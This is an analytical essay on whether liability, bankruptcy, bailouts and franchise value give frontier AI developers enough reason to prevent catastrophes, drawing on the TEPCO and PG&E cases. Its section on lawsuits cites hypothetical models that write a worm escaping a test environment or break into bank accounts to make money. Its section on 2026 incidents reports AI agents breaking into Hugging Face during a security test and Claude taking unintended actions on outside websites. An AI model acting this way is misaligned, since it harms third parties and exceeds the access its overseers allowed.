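Heyes also found little or no hard evidence on whether the cap had made plants less safe. He expects a company to put less effort into safety when it has less to lose, but accepts that regulators may prevent it from cutting corners. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter was confident that the cap raised the risk of an accident but could not say whether by 13% or 35%.

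Trout defends liability caps on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. A cap well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, should therefore leave victims better off. This is a good argument for the total amount that Price-Anderson provides, since few operators could pay $15.5 billion alone. It is a weaker defence of the incentives the Act gives operators. An operator worth $10 billion could lose everything under unlimited liability, but under the Act its own levy is at most about $166 million per reactor.

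A writer quoted by Econlib (2016) offers another defence of the cap, that full compensation would encourage too many people and businesses to settle near reactors. This defence works only if they know about the cap and expect no help from Congress. The cap also gives the operator no additional reason to prevent an accident.

### If developers would perish too

The levy works because the other operators would still be in business after an accident. An AI catastrophe could leave no functioning courts, no solvent companies or, at the extreme, no people. Insurance against smaller disasters might still help if the same precautions prevented larger ones, as Trout suggests. But some people would say that the largest disasters need no insurance because developers already have every reason to avoid them. The argument has four premises:

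1. A large enough catastrophe would kill the people who run AI companies along with everyone else.
2. They want to survive as much as anyone does.
3. They have a reasonable idea of how likely the catastrophe is.
4. Their own decisions determine whether it happens.

They would then take as much care as society could want. This argument doesn't depend on franchise value, since even the head of a worthless company would want to live.

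The first premise holds only for a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. If a disaster killed a million of the world's 8 billion people at random, a given manager would have a 1-in-8,000 chance of dying. A manager who valued survival at $1 billion would count this as an expected loss of just $125,000.

When everyone would die, the second premise is true but not sufficient. Suppose a manager who owns 0.1% of a $500 billion firm decides whether the firm should buy a measure that lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. The manager values the measure at $10 million for the better chance of survival and $5 million for the protection of the shares. Since the manager bears only a thousandth of the cost, it seems the manager would have the firm spend up to $15 billion, three times what it would spend to protect its franchise value. Yet if each of 8 billion lives were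 worth only $1 million, society should be willing to spend $80 trillion on the same measure. The manager would also accept an extra one-point risk of extinction if it earned the firm more than $15 billion in profit.

The winner's curse is a problem for the premise about probabilities. Suppose the true chance that a project ends in catastrophe is 10%, and five developers estimate it at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. Their average estimate is correct. But even if all five want to live and each would go ahead only at a risk below 6%, the two most optimistic developers will proceed with the project.

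Rivals weaken the last premise, but more for some precautions than for others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some other developer causes the catastrophe whatever this one does. A measure that makes this developer's own systems one percentage point safer still reduces the overall risk by 0.8 points. But slowing down might not reduce the danger at all if a less careful rival would take the lead, and could even seem to increase it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, one of the highest figures in the study.

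Fear of dying can therefore make developers adopt fairly cheap safety measures that they believe will work. It can also give them a reason to agree to slow down together, since each would be safer if all did. It doesn't make any of them weigh the lives of 8 billion people, and it has no effect on developers who think the danger is negligible.

### If shareholders own a share of everything

A related argument is that diversified shareholders, such as pension funds, will want a developer to be careful because they bear part of any harm it does to other companies they own. A catastrophe could damage nearly everything they own, so this incentive could be much stronger than it is for an ordinary accident.

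Suppose half the harm in the $50 trillion catastrophe is deaths and injuries, and the other half is damage to companies and property. If the developer's shareholders own a tenth of the damaged companies and property, they lose $2.5 trillion on those holdings, plus the $500 billion developer. Cutting the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth $30 billion to them, compared with $5 billion if they owned only the developer. It is worth $500 billion to society in either case.

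The missing $470 billion reflects both other people's property and the deaths and injuries, which don't appear in anyone's portfolio. A catastrophe that mainly killed poor people could cost the shareholders very little.

The argument also depends on shareholders acting on their interests. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the developer and 0.1% of everything else the catastrophe would damage. The measure is worth $300 million to the fund, but finding out whether the managers are doing enough takes expertise, and the other investors would share the benefit without sharing the cost. Funds may therefore prefer to leave the work to someone else. The argument doesn't apply where a founder with most of their wealth in the company controls its decisions.

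Diversified investors take into account more of the losses from a catastrophe, but also more of the gains from taking the risk. They profit if AI makes their other companies more productive, so they could want the developer to move faster. Diversification gives them the clearest reason to support precautions that cost money without delaying those gains, and the weakest reason to support a long pause.

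## Firms that survive the disasters they cause

In the earlier calculation, the catastrophe ended the firm and its owners lost everything. But real disasters often leave the business running. After a power company burns down a town, people still need electricity, and the company's wires and staff are still useful. Its profits can continue in two ways. The state may rescue a firm it can't do without by lending it money, paying its victims or buying its shares. Or a bankruptcy court may reorganise the firm, so that creditors give up part of what it owes them, often in exchange for shares.

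The incentive to take care depends on who receives the firm's profits after a disaster. Shareholders who would lose everything have as much reason to prevent the disaster as if the firm would close, while shareholders who would keep most of their shares have much less. Managers decide on precautions too, and they may keep their jobs when shareholders lose their money, or lose their jobs when shareholders keep their money.

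### How an expected rescue weakens care

Suppose the state rescues a firm after a disaster with probability q, and the shareholders of a rescued firm keep a fraction k of its value V. Without a rescue they lose everything. Their expected loss from the disaster is then

V × (1 − q × k)

The table applies this to the $500 billion firm and the $2 billion measure that cuts the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point.

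| Chance of rescue | Share of value that owners keep if rescued | Owners' expected loss (billions) | Value of the measure to the firm (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 | 5 |
| 90% | 50% | 275 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 90% | 95 | 0.95 |
| Certain | Nothing | 500 | 5 |

The firm refuses the measure only in the third case. Even a guaranteed rescue does not weaken the shareholders' incentive if they lose everything in it.

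Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for firms taking less care because they expect government help. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse. Besides bailouts, the help can include emergency services, relief for victims, and cheap loans or contracts that help the firm recover. Trout found that such charity seems to have been quite limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response.

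A rescue that wipes out the shareholders restores only part of the incentive to avoid disasters. If the rescue still repays lenders in full, they have little reason to charge a dangerous firm higher interest, which is how government guarantees create rents in banking. Shareholders still can't lose more than the firm is worth.

The threat of dismissal gives managers only a limited incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a chief executive would lose $100 million in future pay after a catastrophe, and a $2 billion safety measure would cut its probability by one percentage point. The measure would save the executive $1 million in expected pay. But if the executive's bonus rises by 0.1% of any cost saved, refusing the measure is worth $2 million. Taking back past bonuses would increase the executive's loss, but the wealth of a few managers is small compared with the harm.

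The threat also has to be believable before a disaster happens. During one, the state needs the firm's engineers and may worry that heavy losses would scare investors away from similar companies.

Rescues could make a firm more careful in one case, where the state helps only after disasters the firm could not have prevented. The firm can then expect to survive longer, so its franchise value rises and it has more to lose from the disasters it can prevent. But someone has to decide which disasters were preventable, and Japan is still arguing about whether Fukushima was.

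### Tokyo Electric Power

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had a near-monopoly on electricity in the Tokyo region, with government-approved prices meant to cover its costs and a return for investors. Its shares closed at ¥2,121 on March 11, 2011, valuing the company at about ¥3.4 trillion. A tsunami that day knocked out cooling at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down.

Unlike America's Price-Anderson Act, Japanese law did not cap a nuclear operator's liability. The operator had to pay for all the damage from an accident, whether or not it was at fault, but needed only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security per site. The law exempted operators from liability for accidents caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply this exemption to TEPCO.

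The official estimate of the total cost almost doubled in 2016, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The Japan Times reported in December 2023 that the government expected another ¥1.9 trillion (The Japan Times, 2023), bringing the total to ¥23.4 trillion, nearly seven times what TEPCO was worth before the accident. *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Japan's Board of Audit warned in November 2026 that dismantling the plant could cost considerably more than planned.

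Letting TEPCO go bankrupt could have hurt the victims. Its bondholders had a legal right to be paid before people claiming compensation, much like the lenders who ranked ahead of accident victims in the New York taxi example. The government instead set up a public body to give TEPCO the money for compensation. In 2012 this body also invested ¥1 trillion in the company in return for shares carrying just over half the votes.

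The Japan Times put the expected support for compensation at ¥15.4 trillion. The state borrows the money, and electricity companies repay the debt from their revenue. TEPCO pays ¥200 billion a year towards compensation and ¥300 billion towards decommissioning, according to its *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). At that rate, TEPCO would need 77 years to cover the ¥15.4 trillion by itself, so much of the money has to come from other power companies and from selling the state's shares in TEPCO. The Board of Audit calculated that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years later if the share price stays where it is, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026).

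TEPCO's old shareholders lost heavily but kept their shares. They would have been left with nothing if TEPCO had paid the whole bill itself. The share price fell by more than 90% within three months of the accident. By April 2026 it had recovered to ¥648, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). That was 31% of its level before the accident. Under TEPCO's 2026 plan, shareholders would continue to receive no dividends and would be diluted further when the public body converts and sells its holding.

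TEPCO also expects future income from its business. The plan depends on restarting reactors at another TEPCO plant, and each reactor would add about ¥100 billion a year to income. In December 2026, TEPCO was considering selling outside companies more than half of its non-nuclear business, according to the Jiji Press report *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). The state might receive a "golden share" that would let it veto major decisions. TEPCO hopes to raise its revenue by supplying electricity to data centres.

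Tokyo Electric Power's president resigned in 2011. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, far more than they could pay. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025, ruling that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

The dispute concerns a 2008 study for TEPCO, which calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, which would have cost tens of billions of yen. Suppose a sea wall cost ¥50 billion. The shareholders stood to lose ¥3.4 trillion, so the wall was worth building for them if it lowered the chance of the accident by at least 1.5 percentage points over the plant's remaining life. If they had expected to keep 31% of their money after a rescue, the wall would have had to lower it by 2.1 points. Measured against the full ¥23.4 trillion, a reduction of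 0.2 points would have been enough. The prospect of rescue therefore mattered much less here than the harm TEPCO's owners could never have paid for.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves about 16 million people in northern and central California. In early October 2017, its parent company's shares traded at about $69, valuing the parent at roughly $35 billion. Fires that month and the Camp Fire in November 2018 led to huge claims against PG&E. The Camp Fire began when a worn hook broke on a power line almost a century old. It killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

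California's courts can make a power company pay for property that its equipment burns even if the company was not negligent. In January 2019, PG&E said its liability for fires could exceed $30 billion, about 85% of what the company had been worth before them. It then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it settles its debts.

PG&E agreed to pay $25.5 billion, about 70% of its earlier value:

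- $13.5 billion went to a trust for fire victims, about half of it in shares
- $11 billion went to insurers and investors holding their claims, which totalled roughly $20 billion
- $1 billion went to local governments and other public agencies.

The trust for victims of PG&E's fires received about 22% of the reorganised company, which made the victims, collectively, one of its largest shareholders. By late 2024 the trust was paying about 70% of the value of each approved claim.

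The old shareholders kept about a quarter of PG&E. The company sold new shares in June 2020 at $9.50 each, 86% less than the price before the fires. Bankruptcy law normally puts creditors ahead of shareholders, but a class of creditors can accept less than it is owed, and the victims voted for the plan. They were also short of time, because PG&E had to settle the bankruptcy by the end of June 2020 to join a new state fund for future wildfire claims.

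PG&E kept its licence. The state regulator approved the plan in May 2020 but added a six-step system of closer supervision that could end in the loss of the licence. The following month PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million. Its chief executive had left shortly before the bankruptcy, and most of the board also changed, but prosecutors charged no executives over the Camp Fire.

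| | TEPCO | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the disaster | ¥3.4 trillion | About $35 billion |
| Cost of the disaster | ¥23.4 trillion (official estimate) | $25.5 billion (settlements) |
| Cost as a multiple of that value | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Later share price compared with the price before | 31% (2026) | 14% (2020) |
| Who controls the company | A public body with over half the votes | Private shareholders |

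The costs are not quite comparable, since PG&E's settlements leave out losses that nobody recovered. The share prices also come from different stages of recovery. A few months after the accident, TEPCO's shareholders had lost more than PG&E's, and anyone who sold then gained nothing from the later rise.

### What the two cases show about rents and care

Both companies had valuable, protected businesses, and both put off work that might have prevented a disaster. So a secure and profitable market is not enough to make a firm careful. But we cannot conclude from these cases that rents had no effect, because they leave out companies that avoided disasters. Tohoku Electric, also a regional near-monopoly, was one such company. Its Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but Tohoku had built it on higher ground and it shut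 down safely.

TEPCO may also have had little franchise value to lose, since in March 2011 it was worth not much more than the book value of its equity. PG&E was worth nearly twice its book equity, which makes it the better test of the hypothesis. Book values are only a rough guide to replacement cost, however.

PG&E's customers could not easily switch to another supplier, however angry they were. Its managers may also have expected the regulator to let the company recover some fire costs through higher prices, as power companies had often done with other costs. Both would have reduced the loss the owners expected.

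PG&E's behaviour after the first fires also doesn't show whether having more to lose makes a firm more careful, because nobody knows how many fires a company with less to lose would have started. In October 2019 PG&E cut off power to more than two million people in dry, windy weather so that its lines would not start fires, but customers bore most of the losses from this precaution. In 2021 its equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

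### Would the state rescue a frontier AI developer?

Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. A disaster must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the government must consider the industry critical to the economy or national security. He thinks the possible disasters clearly meet the first condition and that the industry is coming closer to meeting the second.

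The best reason to expect a government to rescue an AI developer is that the government may depend on it. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A military that had built its planning or cyber defence around one company's models might struggle to replace them quickly. AI developers also share data centres, chip suppliers and lenders with much of the technology industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If a developer of that size could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders could get into financial trouble too.

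The best reason to expect no rescue is that AI developers have rivals. A household in Tokyo or Paradise could not buy electricity over another company's wires, but many businesses can switch to another developer's model fairly quickly. The Defense Department has four AI suppliers, so it could also lose one. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) describes the best models as largely interchangeable, with open and Chinese alternatives only a few months behind. This weakens its conclusion that the two companies are too valuable to let die, at least if the public mainly needs the service and not a particular developer's staff.

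Rivals would help less if the disaster came from a weakness all their models shared, or if the government suspended the whole industry.

Public statements in the United States conflict on whether the government would rescue a failing AI developer. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal "backstop" for data-centre borrowing and then withdrawn the remark, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace one that failed. Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees and should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. But he had also described the federal government as the insurer of last resort for anything that becomes big enough.

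Sacks later said that the country could not afford to "go backwards" on AI investment. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, quotes this remark. The letter also says that OpenAI has offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in itself and that President Trump has called such stakes "a beautiful thing". A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if it let the company fail, and might find it harder to punish the company after an accident.

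Some critics think the help has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill on construction permits contains large favours to the industry. Such subsidies raise franchise value before any accident, so they don't make developers less careful the way a promised rescue does, unless developers take them as a sign that more help would follow.

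Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out public money for the AI industry under any circumstances. Such a pledge could make developers more careful if they believed it, but Trout's argument suggests they might not, because a future government would face strong pressure to break it.

Most of this debate is about what happens if AI companies run out of money, but an accident would be different. A government might rescue a developer whose investors had lost confidence in it, but punish one whose model had killed thousands of people. Trout notes that the more someone expects a serious AI accident to cause a regulatory backlash, the less they should expect a bailout. TEPCO faced a backlash and was also bailed out. Japan took control of the company and shut down its nuclear plants for years, but still paid the company's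 victims.

The government could also preserve the useful parts of a developer without protecting its owners. The developer's models, staff and computing contracts could go to a rival through bankruptcy, or to the state. Schneier and Sanders propose turning failed developers into public agencies, with no generous payoffs for executives or investors. If developers expected this after an accident, their shareholders would have nearly as much to lose as if the business closed.

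The TEPCO and PG&E cases suggest that shareholders may do better than that. In both, the government wanted victims paid quickly and the service to continue, and keeping the existing company was a convenient way to do both. An AI developer's owners would be in a weaker position if rivals could serve its customers, and in a stronger one if the government depended on staff who would leave under new owners. There has been no major AI accident to test this, so developers may reasonably expect some chance of a rescue, but their owners have much less reason than a power company's to count on keeping their shares.

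## What frontier AI developers stand to lose

The earlier calculations used a firm worth $500 billion, but by late 2026 investors valued the leading AI developers at two or three times that. Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion the same month at a value of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

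xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, which was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. Google's parent company and Meta each had a market value in the low trillions in mid-2025, according to Trout. These three have large businesses outside AI, so their market values don't show what investors would pay for the AI work alone. But the owners could lose the other businesses too if an AI accident led to large enough damages and a court did not confine them to a subsidiary.

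The table applies the three earlier accidents to a firm worth $1.5 trillion, with the same percentages of future profits lost and the same damages. The safety measure again costs $2 billion and cuts the probability of an accident by one percentage point.

| Amounts in billions of dollars | Customers harmed | Strangers harmed | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 10 | 400 | 50,000 |
| Owners' loss, firm worth 500 | 310 | 60 | 500 |
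| Owners' loss, firm worth 1,500 | 910 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Value of the measure to the firm worth 1,500 | 9.1 | 1 | 15 |
| Value of the measure to society | 0.1 | 4 | 500 |

The richer firm still does not buy the measure that would protect strangers. Its owners bear 3% of the harm in the catastrophe. The firm would buy the measure only if strangers could recover at least 35% of their losses, compared with 45% for the smaller firm.

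### Could developers pay?

Trout asked in 2025 whether each developer could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most a company can insure. Google's parent and Meta almost certainly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, probably could not.

Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and might have survived by raising more money. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but probably lacked the cash, and its investors might have put in more or rushed to sell. Trout thought xAI was safer, partly because Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion, backed it. But limited liability means Musk would not have to use that fortune to compensate xAI's victims.

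Frontier start-ups are now much richer. Anthropic's share sale raised about $79 billion, and Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Damages of $20 billion would take about a fifth of the combined total, and would equal the full amount OpenAI hopes to raise in its current funding round.

| Developer | Value (trillions) | Could it pay $20 billion? | $200 billion? | $2 trillion? |
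|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 (November 2026) | Yes, from money just raised | Only by raising more | No |
| OpenAI | $1.25 (November 2026) | Probably, if investors stayed | Only if investors stayed | No |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 (June 2026) | Yes, from money raised in June | Only by raising more | No |
| Google and Meta | Low trillions (mid-2025) | Yes | Probably, over time | Doubtful |

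Suppose $105 billion of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value is cash and a court orders it to pay $200 billion, so it has to raise another $95 billion. If the accident has not damaged the business, new investors will provide that money in return for about 7% of the company. If the business has lost half its value, they will want about 14%. If it has lost more than about 93%, Anthropic can't raise the money. So a developer of this size could probably pay for an accident ten times larger than Trout considered, unless the same accident ruined it.

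Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could not raise enough money to pay damages of $2 trillion, which exceed the value of each company. Even if someone bought Anthropic at its full price before the accident, the proceeds would cover at most 75% of what it owed the victims.

Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main reason to expect too little care from AI developers. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The new valuations support him on claims of that size, but the limit on what owners can lose affects every developer when accidents cost trillions.

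### Profits that a disaster could erase

Nearly all of Anthropic's value comes from profits it has yet to earn. Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company had used $126.8 billion of capital without producing any free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) overall. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. At that rate it would take in about $44 billion a year, so investors were paying 34 times its annual revenue, compared with about 25 times for OpenAI.

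After a disaster, victims can collect only from the assets the firm still has. According to Trout, the start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. Courts can't transfer employees to victims as compensation, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

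Developers have also promised to spend heavily on computing. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic has infrastructure commitments of nearly $901 billion. In July, OpenAI had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres. That is well below the $1.4 trillion that Altman mentioned in 2025, although the two figures may cover different things.

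If a developer can't cancel these commitments, they act like debt. Suppose Anthropic's future income is worth $2.4 trillion before it pays for the $900 billion of infrastructure, which leaves $1.5 trillion for shareholders. An accident that reduced this income by 30% would cost the shareholders 48% of their money. If income fell by 63%, they would have nothing left. (This exaggerates the effect, because payments due years from now weigh less today and Anthropic could probably renegotiate some of them.)

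The suppliers would also compete with accident victims for whatever remained. American bankruptcy law generally gives the two groups equal rank unless the suppliers hold security. If $300 billion remained to cover $900 billion owed to suppliers and $200 billion owed to victims, the victims would receive about $55 billion.

These commitments give owners more reason to avoid accidents that drive customers away. They also make it expensive to slow down, because the developer needs rapid growth to pay its suppliers. Trout thinks the most obvious threat to an AI start-up's survival is falling behind its competitors, and that a rare accident seems remote by comparison. He based this on the start-ups' losses in 2025. Anthropic's commitments now equal about 20 years of revenue at its average 2026 rate, so the pressure to grow remains.

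### What the law could charge a developer

Strangers harmed by AI in the United States would mostly rely on tort law, which varies by state and lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are customers.

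They think a developer could plausibly be liable in each of these situations:

- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user asks a model to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts.
- A criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without reasonably effective safeguards.

The criminal's victims would probably have the hardest case to win. Courts often excuse a company if it could not have foreseen that someone would misuse its product. AI developers have publicly acknowledged such dangers, which makes it harder for them to call misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims even when the manufacturers could foresee the misuse.

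Victims normally also have to show that the developer was careless. Courts drop this requirement for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they rarely add to the list. They also usually keep the requirement once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. Some states have fairly strict rules for defective products, but as of 2024, most courts that had considered the question did not treat software alone as a product.

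Victims also have to trace their loss to the developer, and victims of fraud may not know that AI was involved. If another company adapted the model and a third ran it, each can blame the others.

Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10 billion. Victims of a quarter of the thefts discover that AI was involved, half of those can identify the model, and half of those win in court. The developer then pays about $625 million, or 6% of the harm. If it pays ten years later, the cost today is only about $240 million at a 10% interest rate. These proportions are invented, but they show how ordinary obstacles can reduce a large liability to a small one.

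Cases can take years or decades, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and most end in settlements that create no new law. Judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous, so victims could go partly uncompensated even when the developer could pay. Some harms, such as election interference, may not give anyone a claim for physical injury or damaged property.

State laws on frontier AI add fines, but these are tiny compared with the developers' value. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes certain false statements. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, Anthropic took in about $5 million an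 hour in the first nine months of 2026.

Safety rules may matter more through lawsuits than through fines. Courts often treat breaking a law meant to protect the victim as strong evidence of carelessness, and generally treat departures from industry safety standards similarly. A developer that ignored a rule to save money could therefore face damages far larger than the fine.

Two bills proposed in Congress in 2025 would change the damages in the formula for the owners' loss. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would reduce them by protecting developers that publish technical information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would increase them by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue developers under federal law for defective design.

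### What the 2026 incidents cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites during tests and internal use, which it said had minimal impact.

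Neither incident clearly drove customers away. OpenAI ended September with net revenue of $50 billion a year, 77% more than a year earlier, and its sales to businesses had more than doubled. Some of these businesses may still have taken the break-in as a warning about the agents they were buying, and sales might have grown faster without it.

Investors in Anthropic did not seem worried. About six weeks after its report, the company sold shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first suggested.

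OpenAI's value is harder to interpret. In October the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. By November it had raised $11 billion, with perhaps $9 billion to follow, at $1.25 trillion. The $150 billion fall would be a severe punishment if the break-in had caused it, but investors had a more obvious reason to offer less. Dina's report had put annual revenue at nearly $70 billion, and a week later the Financial Times reported only $50 billion.

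A private company's value also comes from occasional deals with a few investors, so it can't show the effect of one event the way a share price can. The lawsuit had just begun in early December. If California won $1 billion, OpenAI would lose 0.08% of its value.

These outcomes fit the earlier finding that companies lose little business when they harm strangers, but the evidence is weak because the incidents did little harm compared with the accidents that worry people most.

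### Why developers have held back

Developers have sometimes accepted delays for safety. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values).

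The more Anthropic's future profits depend on its next model, the more the delay costs it. If all its future profits arrived six weeks late, its value would fall by about $16 billion at an interest rate of 10%. This estimate is probably too high for a simple delay, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, but it leaves out customers who might switch to a rival with a better model.

At a cost of $16 billion, the delay would be worthwhile for the owners if it cut the chance of losing the whole company by about 1.1 percentage points. It would be worthwhile for society even if it cut the chance of the $50 trillion catastrophe by only about 0.03 points.

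Fear of losing franchise value could explain both companies' decisions. Businesses don't want agents that ignore instructions, so a model that fails safety tests may also be a bad product. Better security protects Anthropic's main asset, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from theft.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as an attempt to meet a higher standard, not a response to any particular incident. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely, though a company gives up little by making such statements.

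*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. Giving up the other work these employees could do suggests that the company takes the danger seriously, but managers would make the same transfers whether they expected an accident to ruin their firm or cared about the strangers it could harm.

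Regulation and public pressure are also plausible motives. Amodei used the announcement to call for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on using AI to build more capable AI. A company that expects new rules may act early to influence them, and if those rules also bound its rivals, its own restraint would put it at less of a disadvantage. Anthropic was also under pressure from its critics. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

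Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days. The difference suggests that competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. If Anthropic waits alone, only it loses time, while everyone shares the benefit. A common rule would hold back its competitors as well. But a company might also start with 14 days because it has never tried such a wait.

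Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the offering price, a rise of that size would be worth about $105 billion, over six times the estimated cost of the delay. This does not show that investors reward restraint, though they plainly did not panic at it. They may have thought that a safer company would keep its customers longer, but weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have attracted buyers.

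An expensive precaution that no law required and that protected only strangers would be better evidence of conviction. The improvements to security and alignment are weaker evidence because they also protect paying customers and the company's own property.

### How large profits could help

Large profits have made legal liability a more realistic protection against accidents. In early 2025, Anthropic's owners could have lost at most about $60 billion, or 30% of the cost of a $200 billion accident. They can now lose the full $200 billion. If courts made the company pay, its owners would have reason to take proper care against a much wider range of accidents. This depends on victims being able to win in court, so developers' wealth and effective liability law protect people better together than either does alone.

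A large developer may also suffer more from a backlash against the whole industry. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the public and regulators turned against nuclear power generally, not only the companies responsible. Together with Chernobyl, these accidents strengthened movements against nuclear power as far away as Germany and Switzerland. Trout thinks a comparable AI disaster could damage every developer, or even cause the industry to collapse.

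Suppose an accident at Anthropic led to restrictions that cost it and OpenAI 20% of their value each. Anthropic would lose $300 billion and OpenAI $250 billion, but Anthropic would have no financial reason to count OpenAI's loss. A single company that owned both would count the full $550 billion. It would pay up to $5.5 billion to cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, while Anthropic alone would pay up to $3 billion.

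Having fewer developers could also reduce honest mistakes. Trout mentions the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that somebody takes a harmful step rises with the number of people who can take it, even if all of them mean well. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one made the mistake would be 41%. With two developers, it would be 19%. The difference would be smaller if they all relied on the same faulty tests.

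A shared reputation can also encourage firms to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who feared more damage to the industry. A dominant AI developer would have good reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

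The case for large developers is probably strongest for safety research. The larger a developer's share of the industry, the less of the benefit from its research spills over to competitors. Trout expects these spillovers to matter most for basic research, such as finding entirely new ways to build AI that is safe by design. Developers already have a commercial reason to make small improvements to existing methods, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts.

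In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Some respondents read a description of safety research that included everyday problems such as biased decisions. About the same share of them wanted more priority for it, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The survey measures what researchers thought the field should do, not what companies spend. Anthropic's recent transfers of staff show that a developer's priorities can change quickly.

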